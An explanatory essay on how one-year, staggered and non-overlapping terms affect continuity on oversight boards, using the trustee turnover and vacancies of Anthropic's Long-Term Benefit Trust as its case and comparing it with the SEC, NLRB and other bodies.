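# Staggered and one-year terms on boards that oversee AI developers

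## What are one-year, staggered and non-overlapping terms, and why does the choice matter?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has up to five members, called trustees, who can elect and remove a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. When Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, it expected the trustees to deal mainly with rare and extreme events in which the interests of investors and the public might diverge, and not to intervene in everyday business.

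A board that oversees an AI developer may go a long time between hard decisions. When one comes, it matters whether the members were there for the last one, whether they have been busy interviewing candidates, and whether they feel free to disagree with each other and with the company. All of this depends in part on how long members serve and when their terms end. Companies, charities and public bodies have set these rules in several ways, and the vocabulary is easy to confuse.

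### A board with five seats

A *term* is the fixed period for which a member holds a seat before it must be filled again, by the same person or another. *Tenure* is the total time a person serves, which may span many terms. A member who serves four one-year terms in a row has a term of one year and a tenure of four years.

Whoever designs the board has to decide how long terms last and when they end. *Staggered* terms end on different dates, so only some seats come up at once. *Non-overlapping* terms, also called fully renewing terms, all end on the same date, so the whole board could change in a day. The length of terms and their end dates are separate choices, though people tend to treat them as one, as if short terms had to end together and long ones on different dates. The table shows the month in which each member sitting in January 2027 would finish their term, for a board of five seats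 under four arrangements.

| Seat | One-year, non-overlapping | One-year, staggered | Five-year, non-overlapping | Five-year, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2027 | February 2027 | December 2031 | December 2027 |
| B | December 2027 | April 2027 | December 2031 | December 2028 |
| C | December 2027 | June 2027 | December 2031 | December 2029 |
| D | December 2027 | August 2027 | December 2031 | December 2030 |
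| E | December 2027 | October 2027 | December 2031 | December 2031 |

Company lawyers call a board of directors with staggered terms a *classified board*. It usually has three groups of directors, each serving three-year terms. On a board of five, the groups would have two, two and one members.

How long members stay also depends on the *renewal rate*, the share of members reappointed when their terms end, which the table leaves out. Suppose the five-seat board has one-year terms and a steady renewal rate of 80%, and nobody resigns partway through a year. Every member serves a first year, 80% serve a second, 64% serve a third, and so on. The sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … comes to 5, so the average tenure is five years, the same as with five-year terms and no reappointment. In general, average tenure equals term length divided by the share of members who leave when a term ends. With one-year terms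 and a 90% renewal rate, the average tenure is ten years.

A one-year term also doesn't show whether members will leave together. Over five years, a five-member board with an 80% renewal rate has 25 terms end and five members leave. One member might leave each December, with four experienced colleagues there to meet the newcomer, or all five might stay for five years and then leave on the same day. The term, the renewal rate and the average tenure are the same in both cases, but the *carry-over*, the number of members who remain after a renewal date, is different. It is four every year if one member leaves at a time, but five for four years and then zero if they all leave together.

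Carry-over matters because of *institutional memory*, which is what a body knows about its own past. Members hold some of it, and staff and records hold the rest. A newcomer can read in the minutes that the board rejected a candidate, but the real reason is more often remembered than written down.

In a listed company, shareholders elect the directors and can still vote after every director's term has run out. A *self-perpetuating body* has no outside electorate, since its sitting members choose the new ones. If such a body has five members whose terms all end on 31 December, and they have not yet voted, nobody is left in January with the right to vote. A *holdover rule* prevents this by letting a member stay after the term ends until a successor takes the seat. Even with this rule, each member's reappointment depends on four colleagues whose own reappointments depend partly on that member.

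### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, compare this in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* to the way hospital boards fill their seats. The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove certain directors. At first it could elect one director out of five, rising to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. The trustees also receive advance notice of some major company actions and can request information. By October 2026 the company's board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out that common shareholders elect two directors, holders of voting preferred shares elect one, and the trust elects four. One of the trust's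 seats had been empty since a resignation in May, so its appointees made up only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive breaks ties. The trust can therefore lose its working majority while it searches for a replacement. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned sale of shares to the public, the trust will continue to elect a majority of the authorised seats, while a company owned by the co-founders will have 50.1% of the vote on the others.

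Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, and the Class T stock has no economic rights. In most companies, stockholders elect directors, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in stock. Anthropic argued that this pushes directors to put stockholders' financial interests first, which it thought a poor default for a business whose products may do great harm or great good to people who never signed a contract with it. The trust is supposed to counterbalance that incentive, and a trustee with a large shareholding would be subject to it too. When Anthropic (2026) announced in July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined, it repeated that trustees are independent of both management and investors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the trust had four members and one vacancy in October.

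### A question from a reader in 2023

The 2023 announcement covered terms in a single sentence: trustees serve for one year and elect future trustees. In a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site) that reproduced the announcement, a reader asked why the terms were one year long. Because the trustees had to find their own successors and none of them did the job full-time, the reader feared that searching would take up "a huge fraction of their time". The reader also worried that non-overlapping terms might lead to a loss of institutional memory, and asked whether Anthropic had considered staggered terms.

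The worry about searches was plausible. Anthropic's board had spent a year searching for and interviewing the first five trustees, who were about to serve one-year terms. All five led or had founded another organisation. If every search took that long and nobody stayed on, the trustees would always be searching for successors.

In a reply passed on second-hand to a reader, an unnamed Anthropic staff member said that one year is "the typical term length for board-style positions". The staff member added that members often serve much longer because they can be re-elected, and that in this case the matter was now up to the trustees.

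This answers the worry about searches fairly well. A trustee who stays needs no successor, and a trustee on one-year terms can serve for ten years through repeated renewal. But the staff member did not address the question about staggering. Frequent re-election makes it likely that some experienced members will still be there next year, but it does not prevent them all from leaving in the same year.

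The reader had also assumed that the terms share an end date, which Anthropic never announced. The company gave only the length of the terms and named the voters. Five people who start one-year terms on the same day will finish on the same day, at least the first time. After that, the end dates depend on how long replacements serve. If someone leaves in March and the replacement starts a fresh year, the board ends up with staggered one-year terms that nobody designed. The terms will still end together if the replacement serves only the remaining months.

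Re-election is largely up to the trustees, though Morley and colleagues note that they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments. Changing the length or calendar of the terms could be harder. An amendment that materially alters the trust needs the consent of both the stockholders and the trustees, or else a supermajority of stockholders acting alone. (Until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, the directors' consent could replace the stockholders'.) The lawyers also gave a reason for the one-year term that the staff member did not mention: they wanted trustees to be "frequently reevaluated by their peers". On this account, the short term is a deliberate check on the trustees, and its resemblance to company practice does not explain the choice.

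### Is one year typical?

Most large American companies have one-year, non-overlapping board terms. Spencer Stuart (2025), an executive-search firm that surveys boards every year, reviewed the shareholder documents of 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of the largest listed companies in the United States. It found that 89% of their boards have one-year terms and 11% have three-year terms. Twenty years earlier, the split was 51% and 49%. On boards with one-year terms, every director stands for election each year, normally at the same annual meeting, so the terms don't overlap.

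Directors of those companies usually stay well beyond one year. Sitting independent directors (those with no material tie to management) have served 7.8 years on average, and the 418 who left in the 2025 survey year had served an average of 11.6. Half the boards appointed no new independent director that year. With an average of 9.2 independent directors per board, the 488 companies have about 4,490 of them, so roughly 9% left. At that rate, the average tenure would be almost 11 years, close to the 11.6 years the survey found for departing directors. Departing directors averaged a similar 11.3 years in Spencer Stuart's *2026 S&P 500 New Director Snapshot* (2026).

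Between 2005 and 2025, a large share of these boards moved from three-year to one-year terms, yet new directors rose only from 6% to 7% of all directors. If short terms by themselves drove people out, the increase should have been much larger. Other things also changed, including mandatory retirement ages, which rose and would have kept some directors on their boards longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shorter terms. Still, term length probably has little effect on how long a company director serves.

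According to *Terms and Term Limits*, a guide from BoardSource, an American organisation that advises nonprofit boards, 95% of these boards have fixed terms, most commonly two consecutive terms of three years, and 54% limit the number of consecutive terms a member may serve. BoardSource also recommends staggering terms so that no more than half, and preferably no more than a third, end at the same time. A five-seat board whose terms all end together would exceed both limits. One with three-year terms ending in groups of two, two and one would meet the first limit but not the second, since two seats out of five is 40%.

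The staff member was right about companies but wrong about charities, and it is not obvious which comparison fits the trust. The trustees elect company directors but are not directors themselves, and shareholders don't vote on them each year. They choose their own successors, an arrangement the trust's lawyers compared to a hospital board's. For a nonprofit, the reader's suggestion of staggered terms would have been ordinary advice. A listed company also has a large permanent staff who can remember things for the board, so replacing all its directors at once is less alarming than replacing five part-time trustees.

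Company directors with one-year terms often serve for many years because shareholders nearly always re-elect them. Trustees may well re-elect each other too, but nothing requires them to, so the question is how much a body should rely on habit for continuity. Re-electing a colleague takes only a vote, but replacing one may take months, so a part-time trustee's workload depends heavily on how many votes lead to searches. The effect on independence is harder to predict. A trustee with a one-year term has to satisfy the other trustees every year, and they must hear the views of the chief executive and directors on appointments. This could keep trustees diligent, but it could also discourage them from being difficult.

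## How have the terms of Anthropic's trustees worked in practice?

Five people joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust when Anthropic announced it in September 2023. Three years later, one of them was still a trustee. The other four had left on three separate occasions, so the trust never lost all its members at once, the outcome the reader on the Effective Altruism Forum had feared. But at least one seat was empty for almost all of those three years.

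### The rules Anthropic has published

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, and the trustees have picked every one since. In 2023 Anthropic described the selection of later trustees only as a vote of the trustees. When Richard Fontaine joined in June 2025, Anthropic said the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", and it used similar words when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke joined in 2026. The consultation was probably not new, since the trust's lawyers had mentioned it within weeks of the launch. On joining, Fontaine referred to his conversations with the trust's team and with Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, so at least one trustee had spoken with the people he would oversee before he took his seat.

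Anthropic did not give the length of the new trustee's term in any of these three announcements. The one-year figure comes from the 2023 announcement and from the lawyers' article of the same autumn. The three announcements also don't mention when terms end, the vote a trustee needs for renewal, the grounds for removing one early, a deadline for filling an empty seat, or a holdover rule. When Cuéllar left, Anthropic promised that the trust would choose a successor under its "normal process", but did not describe it.

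Such rules would most naturally appear in the trust agreement, which outsiders could not read for the trust's first three years. In early October 2026 loops complained that the agreement was not public and that the trust had no duty to make public filings about it. On 22 October, in an article published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporter Theo Francis still described the trust's provisions as undisclosed.

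Four days later Anthropic filed its S-1 with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust and founder agreements as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2. The registration took effect on 18 November, when Anthropic priced its shares and expected trading to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

The agreement is therefore now public, and the exhibits contain the current rules on renewal, removal and vacancies. The one-year term in the 2023 announcement was the trust's original rule. The trust has had an amendment procedure from the beginning, so that rule may have changed since.

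### Nine trustees in three years

Nine people have served as trustees. The table counts their service from the day Anthropic announced the appointment, or from mid-month if only the month is known. It counts up to 21 October 2026, the day Kahn reported that Christopher Stubbs had joined and named the other sitting members. The dates and reasons for the first two departures come from *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, and the rest come from Anthropic's announcements and Kahn's report.

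| Trustee | Position when appointed | Joined | Left | Years served | Reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | September 2023 | December 2023 | 0.2 | To avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group | September 2023 | April 2024 | 0.6 | To lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute |
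| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | 2.3 | Term concluded; no other reason given |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | September 2023 | January 2026 | 2.3 | Term concluded; no other reason given |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | Still serving | 3.1 | |
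| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | Still serving | 1.4 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 | 0.6 | To join Anthropic's management |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | July 2026 | Still serving | 0.3 | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 | Still serving | 0.0 | |

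The trustees served 10.8 of a possible 15.4 trustee-years, or 70%, based on five seats over 3.09 years. Because exact dates are missing, the 10.8 could be off by about 0.2 either way. The trust had its full five members only until December 2023, a little under three months. It had four members for about a year altogether and three for nearly 22 months.

If each new trustee took the seat that had been empty longest, Matheny's seat was vacant for 18 months before Fontaine arrived, and Christiano's for 21 months before Cuéllar did. The seats Bahl and Robinson left took six and nine months to fill. The average vacancy lasted about 13 months, longer than a trustee's term. Anthropic's board had found five trustees in a year, less time than the trustees took to fill Matheny's seat.

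During the 18-month gap, the remaining three trustees may have searched slowly, failed to agree, or decided that three was enough for a while. Neither they nor Anthropic has explained the gap. They filled the 2026 vacancies faster, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and the trust was getting more attention.

### Why the trustees left

Anthropic's trustees have had five departures in 10.8 trustee-years, or 0.46 a year per trustee. The comparable rate for independent directors in the S&P 500 was about 0.09, so by this measure trustees have left about five times as often.

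Five departures are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If trustees left independently and at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the true rate would be about 0.15 to 1.1 a year. Bahl and Robinson left together, so the real uncertainty is wider. The trust is also new and unusual, and its early years may not be typical of later ones. Still, even the low end of that interval is above the figure for company directors.

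Three of the five trustees resigned before a one-year term could run out. Matheny left after about three months, and Christiano and Cuéllar left after about seven. Each left because of another job, either one he already had or one he was about to take. Five-year or staggered terms would not have prevented these resignations, because both govern what happens when a term ends.

The kind of person the trust looks for may have more to do with it. The trust has recruited people who run large institutions or are prominent in public policy. Such people get other offers, and their employers may well have dealings with a company like Anthropic.

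Bahl and Robinson are the only two trustees whose departure Anthropic linked to their terms. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that they "have concluded their terms", in the same statement that introduced Cuéllar. The timing is a little odd, because one-year terms that began in September 2023 would end each September, and the announcement came four months after that. Perhaps Bahl and Robinson left in September 2025 and Anthropic waited to announce it until it had a new trustee to present. They may also have stayed on past the end of their terms, or resigned partway through a third year, which Anthropic politely described as concluding their terms. Or their terms may not have run from September 2023.

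If they did leave in September, the trust had only two members, Shah and Fontaine, for four months, and the trustees' combined service was 10.1 years rather than 10.8.

The two dates also imply different rates at which trustees renew each other's terms. Anthropic has not announced any renewals, so they have to be inferred from who stayed. If every term starts when the trustee joins and lasts a year, eight terms had ended by October 2026: three in September 2024, three in September 2025, Fontaine's in June 2026 and Shah's in September 2026. If Bahl and Robinson served until January, trustees stayed on after all eight terms. If the two left in September, trustees stayed on after six of the eight, a renewal rate of 75%.

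The unnamed staff member who predicted in 2023 that trustees would often be re-elected seems to have been right, but the prediction left out resignations. With one-year terms and a 75% renewal rate, trustees would serve four years on average if nobody left partway through a year. The trust has had about one departure for every two years of trustee service, roughly twice that rate, because some trustees left partway through.

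If this turnover continues, each seat would be filled about 66% of the time in the long run, for an average of 3.3 trustees out of five. This estimate divides the average time served (2.2 years) by the sum of that time and the average vacancy (1.1 years). If the trustees keep filling seats as quickly as they filled the last two, in seven or eight months, the share rises to 78%, or 3.9 trustees. These are rough projections from five departures and four replacements, but they suggest that the trust would usually be at least one member short even at the faster pace.

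### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, became a trustee on 21 January 2026. At the time, he planned to leave the Carnegie Endowment in July and return to Stanford University to run a research centre and a scholarship programme. In August he instead joined Anthropic as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy, international engagement and government relations.

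Cuéllar stepped down from the trust to become an officer of Anthropic. While he was a trustee, the company paid him only for his time and service. As an officer, he belongs to the management that the trustees are supposed to be independent of. When it announced the move, Anthropic did not say when the two sides began discussing the job, whether Cuéllar had withdrawn from any of the trust's business in the meantime, or whether the trust has a waiting period for members who want to work for the company.

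Cuéllar's move was bad for the trust's continuity, whatever it did to its independence. Since January the trustees had been Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar. Bernanke joined in July, making four, and Cuéllar left about a month later. The trustees had left his seat empty for 21 months before he took it, and he held it for seven months. His successor will be the third person to hold it since 2023.

### Staggered by accident

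The founding trustees started together but left at different times. Matheny left in December 2023, Christiano in April 2024, and Bahl and Robinson by January 2026. At least two experienced members remained after each departure. The trust came closest to a complete turnover in January 2026, when two of its four members left. Based on the announced dates, the four had served a combined 7.6 years, of which Bahl and Robinson accounted for 4.7, or about 61%. Shah and Fontaine remained, and Fontaine had served for less than eight months.

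Because the vacancies lasted for different lengths of time, the new trustees also arrived at different times of year. If each of them began a new one-year term, Fontaine's would end in June, Bernanke's in July, Shah's in September and Stubbs's in October. The terms would then be staggered, but all of them would end within about five months. If new trustees instead serve out the rest of their predecessor's year, all the terms still end in September. The announcements are consistent with both arrangements.

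If the trustees' terms are staggered, resignations and slow replacements could have caused this without any plan. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explained in October 2026 that Anthropic plans to move its own board to staggered three-year terms once most of the co-founders have gone.

The trustees' experience is unevenly spread. On 21 October 2026 the four sitting trustees had served 4.7 years in total, an average of 1.2 years each. Shah had served 3.1 of those years, about two-thirds. Shah is also the chair and the only current trustee who was serving when the trust put Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, on Anthropic's board in 2024. If Shah left, the longest-serving trustee would be Fontaine, with about 16 months.

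Christiano, the only founding trustee who had made a career of technical AI safety research, left within seven months, and none of the four sitting trustees has a similar background. The trustees who joined after the founding five come from national security, law, economics and physics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. That was partly true from the start, since three of the first five trustees ran charities or health organisations.

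### The empty seat on the company's board

The trustees' main power is to choose directors, and they have been slow to fill a vacancy among them too. Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026 after two years. loops presumed that the reason was a conflict of interest. On 7 October, at least four and a half months later, the trust had still not appointed a replacement, and loops urged it to do so. The seat may still have been empty three weeks after that, when the Reuters report on the S-1 mentioned only three directors whom the trust had elected, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, although the report was not meant to list the whole board.

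Kreps's departure left the board with three trust directors and three others, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi. Under the company's charter, as loops described it, the chief executive can break a tie only if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. If the trust's three directors voted to delay a new model and the other three voted against, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would break the tie and the model would go ahead. A fourth director who sided with the trust's three would reverse the result.

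There is no public sign that such a vote took place. Directors elected by the trust don't have to vote together, and most board decisions probably don't divide people this way. The charter may also have changed, because loops wrote before the share offering and expected it to bring another amendment. But the trust exists for rare conflicts between the public and investors, and a missing vote would matter most in those cases.

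The trustees had four vacancies to fill in 2026. Bahl and Robinson had left the trust, Kreps resigned from the company's board in May, and Cuéllar resigned from the trust in August. By 21 October the trustees had filled two of the vacancies, both on the trust. For most of the time between August and October, two of the five trustee seats and one of the trust's four seats on the company's board were empty at once.

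## How much continuity does each term design guarantee?

At least two experienced trustees stayed on after every departure from Anthropic's trust between 2023 and 2026, but no rule Anthropic has announced required them to. A term schedule can guarantee only that some members' terms continue past a renewal date. Votes and resignations determine whether those members stay and whether the others return.

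### One-year terms that end together

Suppose a board has N seats with one-year terms that all end on the same date. If it reappoints each member independently with probability r, and nobody leaves mid-year, an average of N(1 − r) seats open each year. The earlier formula gives an average tenure of 1/(1 − r) years. The chance that nobody returns is (1 − r)^N, because all N members have to leave on the same date.

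In the earlier example of five seats and an 80% renewal rate, an average of one seat opens each year, members serve for an average of five years, and the chance of losing all five on a given renewal date is 0.03%. With a 50% renewal rate, an average of 2.5 seats open each year, the average tenure is two years, and that chance is 3.1%. Over ten years, the risk of at least one complete turnover is 0.3% at the higher renewal rate and 27% at the lower one.

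| Members who return | Chance at 80% renewal | Chance at 50% renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 4 | 41% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 16% |
| 0 | 0.03% | 3% |

The complete turnover that the reader on the Effective Altruism Forum worried about is therefore very unlikely if colleagues usually re-elect each other. A large partial turnover is a more realistic worry. Even if each member has an 80% chance of re-election, newcomers take three or more of the five seats on 5.8% of renewal dates, and there is a 45% chance of this happening at least once in ten years.

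### Five-year terms, one ending each year

Suppose instead that the five members serve five-year terms without reappointment, and one term ends each December. This board also has one opening a year and an average tenure of five years, but four members always carry over unless someone resigns. The board with one-year terms and 80% renewal keeps at least four members on only 74% of its renewal dates.

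The staggered board has half as much experience, on average, as a board with one-year terms and an 80% renewal rate. Just after a changeover, the staggered board's members have served zero, one, two, three and four years, an average of two. At the same moment, members with one-year terms have served an average of r/(1 − r) years, where r is the renewal rate. At 80%, that is four years.

This happens because members who stay longer are more likely to be on the board at any given time. If the board takes a group photograph each January, a member who stays for fifteen years appears in fifteen photographs, while a member who stays for one year appears in one. With five-year non-renewable terms, everyone appears in five. With yearly renewal, tenures vary from a year to several decades, so long-serving members are overrepresented in each photograph. At 80% renewal, about a third of sitting members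 have served at least five years, longer than anyone on the staggered board, and that third accounts for roughly three-quarters of the board's combined experience.

The board with one-year terms has more experience on average, but no guaranteed minimum. On about 13% of renewal dates, it is left with an average of less than two years' experience, which never happens on the staggered board. Its higher average also depends on a renewal rate above two-thirds. At two-thirds, both boards average two years, and at 50% the board with one-year terms averages only one.

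Part of the difference comes from the ban on reappointment rather than the staggering. If the staggered board reappointed half its members for another five years, average tenure would rise to ten years and average experience after a changeover to seven, and four members would still remain after each changeover. A board can have both long service and guaranteed overlap if it is willing to reappoint members.

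*When Votes Change and Committees Should (Not)* (2020), a paper on voting theory, treats the overlap between successive committees as something an election rule can increase or decrease. Too little overlap can stop knowledge from passing to the next committee, but too much can cause stagnation. The paper gives the example of organising committees that replace only half their members from one edition to the next. The five-year staggered board's 80% overlap is high by that standard.

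### When members leave for the same reason

The assumption that members leave independently is the weakest part of the model. Trustees work together on the same few decisions, and a quarrel or a scandal could drive all of them out. If such an event had a 2% chance of happening each year, the risk over ten years would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, compared with 0.3% from ordinary non-renewal at an 80% renewal rate. The 2% is an illustration, not an estimate, but almost any plausible figure for a shared cause would produce a much larger risk than independent departures do.

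A 2% annual chance of complete turnover would also be hard to detect in advance. It raises the average number of openings only from 1 to 1.08 a year, and most boards exposed to it would go a decade without a complete turnover. The trust's three years without one are therefore weak evidence that its risk is low.

A milder dependence has a similar effect. Suppose the renewal rate is 85% in nine years out of ten but drops to 35% in the tenth because relations have worsened. The average is still 80%. The chance of losing everyone on a given renewal date, averaged over good and bad years, rises from 0.03% to about 1.2%.

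How much staggering helps depends on how members leave. If a majority of shareholders refuses to renew anyone, a five-member board with staggered five-year terms loses only one member that year, but all five can resign in protest at once, regardless of their terms. Resignation is the more relevant danger for the trust because most of its departures have been resignations.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has the same five-year staggered calendar as the model. According to the SEC (2013), its five commissioners serve five-year terms, and one term ends on 5 June each year. The commission still fell to two members on 2 October 2026. According to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Dwindles to 2 Commissioners This Week*, Jaime Lizárraga left in January 2025, Caroline Crenshaw in January 2026 and Hester Peirce that October, and President Trump had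 replaced none of them. The calendar worked as designed, in that no more than one term ended in any year, but it did not ensure that vacant seats were filled.

Early resignation seems to be a wider problem on American commissions. *Disappearing Commissioners* (Feinstein and Zaring, 2024) describes a spate of resignations by commissioners other than the chair and suggests that the growing dominance of chairs may be part of the reason. If so, people leave partly because the job is no longer worth doing, and a longer term would not change that.

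### Converting a five-seat board

A board whose terms all end together can switch to staggered terms by making the first new terms unequal. Suppose five one-year terms end in December 2026 and the board wants three-year terms that expire in successive years in groups of two, two and one. It fills all five seats as usual, then draws lots to decide which two members serve one year, which two serve two years and which one serves three. Every term after that lasts three years.

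| Seats | First term ends | Second term ends | Third term ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | December 2027 | December 2030 | December 2033 |
| C and D | December 2028 | December 2031 | December 2034 |
| E | December 2029 | December 2032 | December 2035 |

The guarantee takes effect at the first renewal date after the draw. In December 2027, the terms for seats A and B end and the other three members stay, if nobody has resigned. From then on, at least three members stay at each renewal date, or four when only seat E's term ends. If the board reappoints 40% of members whose terms end, it has an average of one opening a year and an average tenure of five years, like the two boards compared earlier. Its members average three years of experience after a changeover, halfway between the averages for those two boards.

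The members draw lots because some of them have to take the short terms. If they voted instead, a majority could give the one-year terms to its critics and keep the three-year term for itself.

The US Senate used the same method. Article 1, Section 3 of the US Constitution gave the first senators terms of two, four or six years, so that a third of the seats would come up for election every two years. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Stories*, Tristram Dalton of Massachusetts drew a slip marked "Number One" from a small wooden box on 15 May 1789, which meant that his term and those of six other senators would end within two years. The Senate had 20 members at the time, so its three classes could not be equal in size, and neither can three groups on a board of five.

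The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, also staggers the terms of its fifteen judges, who serve for longer, at nine years each. According to the Centre for International Law's *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* (1945), the UN Secretary-General was to draw lots immediately after the first election, so that five judges would serve three years, five would serve six and the rest the full nine.

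A conversion to staggered terms can also space the openings unevenly. The Tahoe Fund's *Designation of Director Terms* (2011) is a one-page plan by a small American charity to stagger its board "to assure continuity". Half the members were to serve two years and half three, and members whom the board reappointed would then serve three-year terms. Half the seats would therefore come up in 2013, the other half in 2014 and none in 2015, and the pattern would then repeat. The plan guarantees that half the board stays each time, but adding a third group with a one-year first term would have raised that to about two-thirds and created the same number of openings every year.

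A board that adds members can stagger its terms without shortening those of sitting members. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) rules on disputes between American employers and workers. When Congress enlarged it from three members to five in 1947, it gave one new member a five-year term and the other a two-year term. The statute gives their successors five years each (GovInfo). A trust with two empty seats could do something similar by giving the newcomers first terms of different lengths, without changing its sitting members' current terms.

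State laws for nonprofit corporations generally leave the number of groups to the organisation. Vermont General Assembly's *Staggered terms for directors* permits between two and six groups, and West Virginia Legislature's *Staggered terms for directors* permits up to five. Under either law, a five-seat board could have one term end each year. These laws do not govern Anthropic's trust, but they suggest that legislators regard staggering as an ordinary option for a board of this kind. The main drawback of converting is that members go longer between votes on their seats. Whoever draws the three-year term serves two extra years before colleagues next review them, so the trust would lose some of the frequent peer review that its lawyers wanted from a one-year term.

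### Keeping the dates apart

Staggered terms can end up expiring together when members leave early. Suppose that on the five-year board one member's term ends in December 2027, and a colleague whose term runs to December 2030 resigns on the same day. If both replacements start new five-year terms, both terms will end in December 2032. Further resignations could make more terms end at the same time.

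The usual remedy is to have a replacement serve only the rest of the predecessor's term, so the seat's term still ends on its original date. The International Court of Justice and the NLRB both do this, and so do Minnesota nonprofits unless their articles or bylaws provide otherwise, under the Minnesota Legislature's *2018 Minnesota Statutes* (2018). Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why President Obama Likely Will Nominate a Republican for Two Terms* notes that most financial regulators also have terms fixed to the calendar rather than to the date of a member's confirmation.

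The rule has kept the end dates of the SEC's five terms a year apart despite its shortage of commissioners. In November 2026, when three seats were empty, Trump nominated Kristin Johnson to Crenshaw's old seat and Steven Levine to Peirce's. *Trump nominates Johnson, Levine to fill SEC's empty commission seats* (Almazora, 2026) reported that Johnson's term would end in June 2029 and Levine's in June 2030. The two sitting commissioners' terms end in 2028 and 2031, leaving 2027 for the fifth seat, which had no nominee.

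The drawback is that newcomers get shorter terms. Almost two and a half years of Johnson's five-year term had passed when Trump nominated her. At the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a sister regulator which had one commissioner left, Trump nominated one person for a term ending in 2031 and another for a term ending in April 2028, about 17 months later. A busy candidate might reasonably turn down the shorter term.

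### What happens when a term ends and nobody has filled the seat

When a replacement arrives late, the seat is empty unless a holdover rule lets the previous member stay on. The Congressional Research Service's *Appointment and Confirmation of Executive Branch Leadership* notes that these rules are particularly common for regulatory and other collegial boards. Trustees of the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, serve six-year terms and may stay until a successor has qualified; the center's *Board of Trustees* mentions no time limit. Judges of the International Court of Justice also stay until they are replaced, and then finish any cases they have begun. Minnesota's nonprofit law combines a default term of one year with a default holdover rule, so a board still has directors if it forgets to hold an election.

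The SEC's holdover rule lets commissioners stay for only about 18 months after their terms end. Peirce stayed for 16 months after her term ended in June 2025, when Crenshaw was already about a year past the end of her own term. Without the rule, and with the same appointments, the SEC would have been down to two commissioners in June 2025, 16 months earlier than it was.

The NLRB has no holdover rule, so members must leave when their terms end. In January 2025, Trump fired one member, Gwynne Wilcox, which left two people on a board that needs three to decide cases. Marvin Kaplan's five-year term ended that August, and Taft's *NLRB Inches Closer to Full Strength* recounts that this left a single member. A holdover rule would have kept Kaplan on the board, but the board would still have been one member short of the number it needed to decide cases.

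*No vacancy* (Madonna and Ostrander, 2016) compared major American commissions with and without holdover rules. Commissions with the rules had fewer empty seats, and the Senate confirmed their nominees faster. The faster confirmations might seem surprising, since filling a seat is less urgent while the old member is still serving. A possible reason is that blocking a nominee achieves less when the old member stays. That reason would not apply to a body like Anthropic's trust, which has no Senate to obstruct it, so the finding on empty seats is more useful there than the finding on speed.

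Holdovers pose a further problem on a self-perpetuating body, because the members who benefit from a delay also run the search. If they can stay until they agree on successors, a one-year term can last indefinitely. A cap like the SEC's prevents this, but it leaves the seat empty if the search takes longer. The trust's vacancies have lasted about 13 months on average, so a six-month cap would often have run out before a successor arrived, while an 18-month cap would usually have been enough. A holdover rule also helps only when the outgoing member is willing to stay, so it could not have kept seats filled when trustees left for other jobs.

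### How quickly a new majority can form

Overlap between members' terms preserves a board's institutional knowledge, but it also slows down anyone who wants to change the board. A new majority on a five-seat board needs three seats. The table gives the shortest and longest time that someone who controls every appointment would wait to fill a third seat, if members leave only when their terms end. On the one-year staggered board, terms end every two months from February to October, as in the earlier example.

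| Calendar | Members certain to remain after a renewal date | Members certain to remain a year later | Wait for a new majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year, non-overlapping | 0 | 0 | 0 to 12 months |
| One-year, staggered | 4 | 0 | 4 to 8 months |
| Three-year, staggered in groups of two, two and one | 3 | 3 | 1 to 2 years |
| Five-year, staggered | 4 | 4 | 2 to 3 years |
| Five-year, non-overlapping | 0 | 0, in a year when terms end | 0 to 5 years |

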